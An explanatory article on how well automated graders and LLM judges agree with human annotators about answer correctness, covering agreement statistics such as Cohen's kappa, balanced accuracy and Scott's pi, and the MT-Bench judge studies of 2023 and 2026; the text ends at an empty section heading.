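# Agreement between automated graders and people on whether model answers are correct, and how models and people label evaluation data together

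## What a correctness label is and how agreement on it is measured

A correctness label is a verdict on a language model's answer to a question, either "correct" or "incorrect". Some schemes add "invalid" for answers that break off or never address the question. A model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models, is the share of its answers labeled "correct". Automated graders, rather than people, usually assign the labels because one benchmark run can yield thousands of answers and developers repeat the run for each new model.

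The resulting score is more trustworthy the more closely the grader's labels match those that careful people would give. Researchers check this by asking people to label a sample of the same answers and computing a measure of agreement. Most of these measures are decades older than language models and come from psychology, survey research and medical testing. They are simple to compute but easy to misread, especially when nearly all the answers in the sample are correct.

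One labelled item consists of a question, the reference answer that the benchmark stores with it, the model's answer, and the label. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the labelling as a function of the question q, the response r and the reference a, which returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here ε extracts the final answer from the response, and ψ tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Either step can fail. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, may produce several candidate answers and retract some of them. A grader that extracts a retracted candidate will mislabel a correct response, even if its equivalence test is good. The test must also treat "one hundred" and "100" as the same answer, as well as equivalent algebraic expressions written in very different forms.

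### Matching the reference and being true

That function labels a response correct if it is equivalent to the reference, without checking whether the response is true. Any flaw in the reference, such as an outdated fact or a list that omits an acceptable alternative, therefore carries over to the label.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often labels based on reference answers differ from factual correctness. They drew answers from EVOUNA, a collection of answers by five question-answering systems to short factual questions, each labelled using reference answers. Two annotators labelled 400 of the answers without seeing the references, looking up the facts themselves, and a third person settled their disagreements. By the paper's weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA labels "incorrect" are factually correct,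 while only about 4% of those it labels "correct" are factually wrong. On such questions, a match with the references is good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is rather poor evidence that it is wrong. Language models that grade using only the references also tend to mark down correct answers that don't match them. On a small sample of 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to the annotators, these graders gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

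Graders can also judge whether an answer is true when they have been told to judge whether it matches the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They replaced the reference with a false answer, wrote one candidate that agreed with the false reference and one that agreed with the original, and had 13 models grade both. A grader that follows its instructions accepts the candidate that matches the false reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random replacement cut the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 98.5% to 49.8%. The loss nearly vanished when the replacement was the answer that the grader itself would have given, which suggests that the model's stored knowledge caused the loss, not the task format. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of such graders, though GPT-5, a newer model, lost at most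 2.8 points in any of the random or plausible swaps. Overriding a false reference is an error if "correct" means "matches the reference", but not if it means "true".

The instructions given to annotators therefore determine what an agreement figure measures. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) told annotators to accept a trivia answer if it meant the same as a reference answer. Individual annotators agreed with the majority verdict on 98.5% of answers. Feng and colleagues' annotators, who had to establish the facts, disagreed with each other on 44 of 400.

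Reference answers suit some tasks better than others. In a test on 500 pairs, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.919 for a grader with the reference and 0.645 for one without the reference or background knowledge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good items a grader accepts and the share of bad items it catches. Part of the advantage arises because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference. With summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the reference led the grader to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was within noise under one of the two scoring methods. The rest of this section assumes the favourable case, a question with essentially one right answer that may be written in many ways.

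### Three kinds of grader and three comparisons

The oldest kind of grader is a set of rules. A program finds the final answer by pattern matching, may simplify the algebra, and compares the result with the reference. Hugging Face's Math-Verify is a widely used example. Another kind is a general language model, which receives the question, the reference and the answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Much of the literature calls this an "LLM judge". A third kind is a trained verifier, a model, often a small one, trained on labelled items specifically to grade answers. Examples are the xVerify models, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and *CompassVerifier* (2025).

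When rule-based graders make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such graders on mathematics and found that the answers they accept are almost certainly correct, but that the share of correct answers they accept drops to 78% on a hard dataset. That share also fell as the models under test got stronger, since stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to parse, so a grader can become less accurate even if its rules stay the same. In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact string matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

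When a rule-based grader and a strong general model disagree about an answer, the model is usually right. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 gave different verdicts and compared both with human labels, which agreed with o3 in 94% of cases. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it cannot show how often both graders make the same mistake.

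Agreement studies compare person with person, grader with person, or grader with grader. Agreement between people shows how well defined the standard of correctness is. Agreement between grader and person is the validation that matters for a benchmark. Comparing graders with each other is inexpensive and needs no people, but two graders can share an error, so high agreement between them is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Low agreement is more informative. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that even the same model can give different labels under different prompts, so at least one prompt must produce wrong labels.

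### The four counts and what people compute from them

With two possible labels, every measure of agreement comes from four counts. Suppose people label 1,000 answers and call 900 correct and 100 wrong. A grader accepts 870 of the 900 correct answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 870 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false positives, FP) | 920 |
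| Grader rejects | 30 (false negatives, FN) | 50 (true negatives, TN) | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

"True" and "false" here mean agreement with the people, who serve as the standard. With N for the total number of answers, the usual measures are these:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (accuracy) | (TP + TN) / N | 92.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 94.6% |
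| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 96.7% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | 50.0% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 95.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | 73.3% |
| Cohen's κ | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.51 |

In the formula for κ, pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement, which is the raw agreement expected if the two labellers kept their overall label frequencies but assigned labels independently of each other. People call 90% of the answers correct and the grader accepts 92%, so by chance both would say "correct" on 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8%, for a chance agreement of 83.6%. The raw agreement is 8.4 points higher, out of a possible 16.4, so κ is 8.4 / 16.4, or about 0.51. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than independent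 labelling, and negative values mean worse agreement than that.

The grader has 92% raw agreement but passes half of the wrong answers. On the same set, a grader that accepted every answer would have 90% raw agreement and an F1 of 94.7%. Its F1 would be that high because the formula leaves out true negatives. Its κ would be exactly 0.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, reports results with the opposite pattern. Its grader and human raters both said "correct" on 61.2% of answers and both said "incorrect" on 27.1%. The grader accepted 0.9% that the raters rejected, and rejected 10.8% that they accepted, often because an answer was right but underspecified. Raw agreement is 88.3%, lower than in the invented example, so choosing by raw agreement would favor the invented grader even though this one is better. These figures imply that it rejects 97% of wrong answers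 and accepts 85% of correct ones, with a κ of about 0.74.

### What happens when one label dominates

The true positive rate and the true negative rate each look at one class of answers only, so the mix of correct and incorrect answers does not enter into them. Nearly everything else on the list moves with the mix. Here is the same grader, with the same two rates, on three sets of 1,000 answers:

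| Share correct, by people's labels | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 73.3% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| Chance agreement | 50.0% | 83.6% | 95.3% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 65.9% | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 78.4% | 95.6% | 98.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

Raw agreement rises steadily as wrong answers get rarer, simply because the grader is good at accepting answers, while κ rises a little and then falls sharply. The fall is easier to see when the formula is written as κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ), or one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to chance disagreement. In the set with 99% correct answers, chance disagreement is only 4.7%, so an actual disagreement of 3.8% gives a low κ. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low κ the kappa paradox. The low κ is still a fair description of the grader's rejections on that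 set, since it rejects 38 answers and is right about only 5 of them. However, κ does not measure a property of the grader that carries over to another set.

Papers disagree on whether to use κ when labels are imbalanced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) favors κ over F1 on the grounds that most labels are likely to be negative and κ is robust to imbalance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves κ out because its validation sets are skewed by design. κ is a safer choice than F1, as the grader that accepts everything shows, but the table above shows that κ is not robust to imbalance. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), which compares three models as annotators, the models agree on a high percentage of items in one category, but the low κ there shows that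 this agreement is mostly due to the imbalance. The average κ in that comparison was 0.118.

Some papers also report an adjusted version of kappa. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement between people on labels that are mostly "correct", and gives a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853 as the more informative figure. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to raw agreement. In the worked example, PABAK is 0.84 even though the grader marks half the wrong answers as correct.

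Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for dropping the agreement coefficients when the purpose is to choose a grader. Their starting point is what a grader does to a score. If a share x of a model's answers is correct, the grader will report

y = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

The grader in the example gives a score of 92% to a model that is right 90% of the time and 73% to a model that is right half the time, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to under 19. The grader multiplies every gap by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.47 here. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Anyone who knows the two rates can also invert the formula to correct the score, a step covered later in the case of the 366 faulty programs.

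In one of their cases, which grader scores higher depends on the measure. Among 1,000 responses with 83 violations of a safety rule, grader A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while grader B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on raw agreement and F1, and also on κ if one computes it from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38). A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). A is better for comparing violation rates between models, because it preserves more of the true differences. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the grader that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. They left κ out of the simulation, and they drew both error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated graders were far worse than any that researchers would consider.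 Balanced accuracy is also still imprecise when one label is rare. With 100 wrong answers in the sample, a true negative rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 points; with 10 wrong answers, the standard error is 16 points.

The formula also assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on every model, which is often false. Thakur and colleagues found that one small grader scored some models higher than people did and others much lower. They also found that graders with more than 90% raw agreement can assign scores that are over 10 points off. A single model's score cannot be off by more than the share of its answers on which the grader and people disagree, so the 90% is presumably an average over the nine models in the study.

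The effect of labelling errors also depends on which answers they fall on. Feng and colleagues compared rules for turning a model's stated confidence into a probability that its answer is correct, and scored each rule by the mean squared gap between probability and label (the Brier score, where lower is better). On 141 answers, the rules that scored best under exact-match labels beat the raw confidence by 0.239, but under human labels they were worse than it by 0.103. Exact matching's only errors were rejections of correct answers, and each one favoured whichever rule had given that answer the lower probability. This follows from the algebra of the score, but the size of the reversal is uncertain, because on new questions the effect shrank to 0.017, with an interval that includes zero.

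### Five statistics that are one number

Papers on graders often print a row of coefficients. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that on binary labels five of the common ones are the same number: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's τ_b, the phi coefficient φ and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Pearson's formula, applied to zeros and ones, reduces to

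φ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

and the Matthews coefficient has this formula by definition. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks. With only two values in the data there are only two ranks, so ranking just shifts and stretches the scale, and Pearson's correlation is indifferent to that.

Kendall's τ_b compares pairs of answers. In the worked example, the labellers rank a pair the same way when both accept one answer and both reject the other, which gives 870 × 50 = 43,500 pairs. They rank a pair in opposite ways when only the people accept one answer and only the grader accepts the other, which gives 50 × 30 = 1,500 pairs. τ_b divides the difference, 42,000, by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that the people tell apart (900 × 100) and the number that the grader tells apart (920 × 80). The result is 0.516, the same as φ. A table that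 lists all five coefficients for binary verdicts therefore contains only one piece of evidence. However, the same paper's survey of 24 grading systems shows multiple correlations mainly on graded scores, where they do differ, and records no system that reports several of them on raw binary verdicts.

Cohen's κ is close to this common value without being equal to it. Written out in counts, it has the same numerator as φ:

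κ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / ½[(TP + FP)(TN + FP) + (TP + FN)(TN + FN)]

The denominator of κ is the arithmetic mean of two products, and the denominator of φ is the geometric mean of the same two. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so κ is never further from zero than φ. The two coefficients are equal when FP = FN, meaning the grader accepts exactly as many answers as the people do. The gap between them therefore measures how far the grader's acceptance rate differs from theirs. In the set with 90% correct answers, the grader accepts 92% and the people accept 90%, and the coefficients are nearly equal (κ = 0.512, φ = 0.516). In the set with 50% correct answers, the grader accepts 73% and the people accept 50%, and κ is 0.47 while φ is 0.53.

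Thakur and colleagues object to κ for the opposite reason, that its chance term uses each labeller's own frequencies and so adjusts away a difference they want to measure. They use Scott's π, which has the same form as κ but computes chance agreement from the pooled frequencies of both labellers. On the half-correct set, π is 0.44. The two objections are compatible, because a widening gap between the labellers' acceptance rates does not in itself lower φ, but it lowers κ somewhat and π most.

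None of these coefficients shows whether the grader more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. If the two error counts in the worked example were swapped, so that the grader rejected 50 correct answers and accepted 30 wrong ones, raw agreement, F1, κ and φ would not change. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask authors to report the four counts, or at least precision and recall, alongside any coefficient.

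### Answers that the grader cannot assess

Many automated graders can return a third verdict, "cannot assess", and so can people. Rao and Callison-Burch use a table of 100 judgments to show that the usual ways of handling this verdict are not interchangeable. They label criteria in a marking scheme "met" or "unmet", but the arithmetic is the same for "correct" and "incorrect".

| | Grader: met | Grader: unmet | Grader: cannot assess |
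|---|---|---|---|
| People: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| People: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| People: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Dropping every item on which either side abstained leaves 70 items, with raw agreement of 71% and κ of 0.42. These figures measure how well the grader does when both sides give a verdict. Counting abstentions as "unmet" keeps all 100 items and gives 70% and 0.39, which measure how well the grader separates clear successes from everything else. Keeping "cannot assess" as a separate label gives 60% and 0.37. These figures reflect whether the grader abstains on the same items as people do, and unless disagreements are weighted, they treat confusing "met" with "unmet" as no worse than confusing either with an abstention.

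Dropping abstentions is harmless only if they occur at random, and recoding them as "incorrect" is safe only if the answers really are failures. Feng and colleagues found that 79% to 89% of the answers on which four earlier graders had returned "cannot judge" were correct. In their pilot sample, 82% of the answers with a verdict were also correct, so correct answers do not necessarily attract abstentions, but recoding the abstentions as "incorrect" would have produced mostly wrong labels. Recoding is still common. *CompassVerifier* counts the label "invalid" as incorrect in its main results so that verifiers with two labels and with three can appear in one table. This is defensible when "invalid" describes the answer rather than the grader's uncertainty.

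Studies should also report the abstention rate, because it varies with both model and prompt. In the study by Feng and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the ordinary grading prompts, but only 0.1% under the study's own structured form. Rao and Callison-Burch write that a κ of 0.7 with 40% abstentions is not comparable to a κ of 0.7 with 5%.

### More than two labellers, and what counts as a good κ

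Cohen's κ is defined for two labellers. For a panel of fixed size, researchers use Fleiss' κ, which averages agreement over all pairs of labellers and calculates chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies. Despite its name, it generalizes Scott's π rather than Cohen's κ. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) used it for a panel of people and a panel of graders, and found higher agreement among the people. Krippendorff's α is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also works with graded scales and when not everyone labelled every item. *Tiny Moves* (2026) computed α for two people and a model together, and also for each pair separately. Reporting the pairs is better practice because a single figure for a mixed panel can hide a grader that disagrees with everyone. On complete binary data from labellers with similar acceptance rates, Fleiss' κ, α and the average φ over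 pairs are nearly equal.

Papers often translate κ into words. The most popular scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, those up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for the boundaries. Fleiss chose different ones, with "excellent" starting at 0.75, and *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard while noting that many texts require 0.80. The words are conventions, and they can mislead because κ depends on label frequencies. On the Landis and Koch scale, the grader in the worked example is "moderate" on one set of answers and "slight" on another. Changing the items can also move κ into a different category. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a validation of medical concepts in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a κ of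 0.78 with human annotators, and 0.24 after the researchers perturbed the concepts.

Agreement between people on the same items is a better comparison, because it comes from the same mix of labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, the grader agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other: 86.7% of judgments (κ = 0.71) against 88.9% (κ = 0.76). The gap is larger in *Beyond Case Law*, at about 0.74 between grader and people against 0.88 between people. With several annotators, one can also check whether the grader's agreement with people falls within the range found among the people themselves, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does. That test is lenient when the people differ a lot. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 on one of the three scores,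 so the grader's 0.77 was well within the range. On another score, the experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the grader's 0.82 was at the bottom of the range.

Differences of a few hundredths also need a confidence interval before they are interpreted. The usual method is the bootstrap, which recomputes κ on many random resamples of the data. Rao and Callison-Burch advise resampling whole items rather than single judgments, because judgments on the same item tend to be wrong together. The same reasoning applies when several models answer one question, because the grader compares all their answers with the same reference answer and may mislabel every one of them if that reference is faulty.

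## MT-Bench: the 2023 agreement study and its re-measurement in 2026

Language models became standard graders largely because of a result in the 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to compare chatbots than paying people to vote. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

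MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and every question has a follow-up. Most are open-ended and have no reference answer, so a person or a model reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. These verdicts are preferences rather than correctness labels, but the same measures of agreement apply.

### Agreement with and without ties

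Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and the open models Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight labellers, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also judged each pair of answers, in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the study counted its verdict as a tie.

Zheng and colleagues define the agreement between two kinds of judge as the probability that a random member of each kind gives the same verdict on a random question. For people with people, the two members must be different persons. These are the results for the first question of each conversation:

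| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 again agreed with people on 66% and 85% of comparisons, and people agreed with each other on 67% and 82%.

GPT-4's lead over people in the right-hand column comes partly from how agreement is defined. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. A fairer ceiling is the agreement rate of a judge that always votes with the majority, which would be 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 is 15 points below that ceiling with ties and 5 points below it without, although the majority among only two or three votes is partly luck.

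Excluding ties removes about a third of GPT-4's comparisons with people, and it makes judges of unequal quality look alike. With ties excluded, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 both agree with people 85% of the time. But Claude-v1 gave far fewer clear verdicts, and with ties included its agreement is 12 percentage points lower than GPT-4's.

When a labeller's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the interface showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. If the published figures include changed votes, they overstate the agreement that independent labelling would have produced.

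The study spread quickly because rule-based graders cannot handle open-ended answers, human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and a model judge can explain its verdicts. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the benchmark, also released 3,300 expert votes that were free to use, with a notebook for computing agreement. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with people as the most important test of a judge, since judges were meant to replace human annotation.

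### The biases of 2023 and the mathematics test

Zheng and colleagues also tested the judges for position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. They had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the changed verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders in 98.8% of cases.

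To test for length bias, the 2023 study took 23 answers that each contained a numbered list and inserted a rephrased copy of the list, which added words but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, and GPT-4 preferred it twice. The study also tested whether judges preferred their own answers, but it had too little data to tell.

The finding on mathematics bears most directly on correctness labels. GPT-4 compared answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it failed when it called an incorrect answer correct. With the ordinary prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When the prompt told it to solve the problem before judging, it failed 6 times, in many cases because it copied an error from one of the answers. In a third version,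 the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written without seeing the answers, and the failures fell to 3. Twenty verdicts on ten questions are a small sample, but the drop from 14 to 3 is large.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. The study compared about 541,000 judgments, collected in 118 runs, with each benchmark's own labels. It measured all 21 judges' agreement with those labels on the three benchmarks and their bias on MT-Bench. Seventeen of the judges also judged MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, and with the answers in both orders.

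Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) based the labels in *JudgeBench* on correctness instead of preference. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, checked the answers automatically, and kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, style gives little indication of which is correct. A second model also checked each label, to remove answers that had failed only because of their format. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). In 2024, GPT-4o was only slightly better than random guessing at picking the correct answer in each pair.

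The other benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one on prompts about chat, reasoning and safety. Its standard loading script for judges always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "first" and every judge has a κ of exactly 0. Norman and colleagues therefore randomized the order.

The results for seven of the judges show the range. Repeatability is Krippendorff's α across repeated runs on MT-Bench, and a flip is a verdict that changes when the answers switch order.

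| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Repeatability | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
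| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Across all 21 judges, κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. The strongest judges thus agree with the labels far more closely when one answer is objectively right than when the label is a human preference.

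### Where the gap between raw agreement and κ comes from

On MT-Bench, κ is 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They describe the benchmark as having three balanced labels and chance agreement of about one third, and write that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a κ near 0.48.

The formula for κ does not give that result. With chance agreement of one third, raw agreement of 85% gives a κ of 0.78. With two equally common labels it gives 0.70. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the gap:

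pₒ − κ = (1 − pₒ) · pₑ / (1 − pₑ)

The gap grows with chance agreement, so balanced labels, which keep chance agreement low, should keep the gap small. For 84.9% and 0.51 to describe the same items, chance agreement would have to be 69%. With two labels, that would mean people and the judge each favor the same label, choosing it about 81% of the time.

A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while κ appears to include them. If κ covers all three labels and chance agreement is one third, a κ of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. On this reading, about 17 points of the best judge's 34-point gap come from dropping the ties and about 16 from chance. If judges declare far fewer ties than people do,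 chance agreement is a little higher and dropping the ties accounts for about 15 points. When raw agreement and κ are computed on the same items, they differ by about 15 points, with or without ties.

The 2023 figures already implied a similar κ. GPT-4's 66% agreement on three labels corresponds to a κ of about 0.49, and the best judge of 2026 reached 0.51. Agreement between people is no higher. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.478 between people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people, on 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human ratings. This α treats a tie as lying between the two preferences, so it is not strictly comparable with κ. Still, a κ of about 0.5 on MT-Bench probably reflects differences in people's preferences more than any weakness of the judges.

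The other two benchmarks support this account. When two labels are equally common, the gap equals the rate of disagreement. Average raw agreement is 79% on JudgeBench and 91% on RewardBench, so the gaps should be about 21 and 9 points. The paper's tables give 24.0 and 10.4. The gap is smaller on RewardBench because the judges make fewer errors there. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to a move from balanced to imbalanced labels, but imbalance would widen the gap, and their randomization balanced the labels on RewardBench.

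The remaining few points suggest that κ includes items that raw agreement leaves out on these benchmarks too. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower κ (0.84 against 0.88). If labels are evenly split and both figures cover the same items, the model with higher raw agreement must also have the higher κ. The order could reverse if only κ counts the judge's ties or unreadable verdicts.

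### Why judges change places between benchmarks

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Norman and colleagues give two reasons. The judges' κ scores span only 13.5 points on MT-Bench, compared with 60.4 on JudgeBench, so small differences determine a judge's MT-Bench rank. The benchmarks also test different abilities, since a judge can prefer the same answers as people without being able to tell which of two proofs is correct.

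On MT-Bench, the graders ranked 5th and 17th differ by only 0.035 in κ. With 2,391 comparisons, each κ has a standard error of roughly 0.014 if the comparisons are independent, and probably more because they all come from the same 80 questions. The order in the middle of the ranking therefore means little. MT-Bench and JudgeBench also measure different things. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. A better model can't gain much on MT-Bench because people agree with each other on its labels only two thirds of the time.

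Some of the movement comes from how the benchmark and the study were set up. JudgeBench consists of questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently, so it may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself, as Tan and colleagues note. Norman and colleagues tried to switch off the reasoning that newer models write before a verdict, so that all judges worked under similar conditions. Their configuration list includes no such setting for Minimax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B, which climbed 12 and 6 places on JudgeBench. These two may have been able to reason through the problems at greater length than GPT-5.4, whose reasoning was off.

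### Position and length bias in newer judges

The median judge in the 2026 study flips on about 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B flips more than three times as often on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flip less often there than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues also report a position bias score, which measures how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. If a judge never declares ties, this score can be at most half its flip rate. But Qwen 3 8B has a score of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189, so the flip rate is easier to interpret.

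A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped can also reflect random inconsistency, because some judges change their verdict even when given the same prompt twice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) subtracts these random changes. After this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts for each of five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Position bias has become small in current general models, but it persists in small or specialized ones.

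Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flips do little harm when the goal is to rank texts or models. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Flipping one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by exactly the difference in strength between the two texts. Most flips occur between texts of nearly equal strength, where a flip barely changes the log-likelihood.

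They tested this with six small judges on school texts and student essays that people had rated. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's, which kept 78%. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on pairs far apart in quality had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not significant with so few data points.

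That argument does not apply to correctness labels. When one answer is right and the other wrong, one of the two verdicts in every flip must be an error. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 36.7% on JudgeBench therefore means that at least 18% of its verdicts are wrong, averaged over both orders. Judging in both orders reveals these cases but requires twice as many judgments. Graders that compare a single answer with a reference avoid this form of the problem because they have no pair of answers to swap.

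Length bias looks almost negligible in the 2026 study. All 21 judges score below 0.011, and 17 score below 0.005, though Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and warn against generalizing. Lukassen and colleagues found that the preference for longer answers has reversed. They had a model pad the better of two answers, and all five 2026 language models rejected the padded answer often enough to count as biased, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padding. A test that pads only the worse answer misses this bias, because a judge that penalizes padding will then pick the better answer.

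### Why a judge that repeats itself can still be wrong

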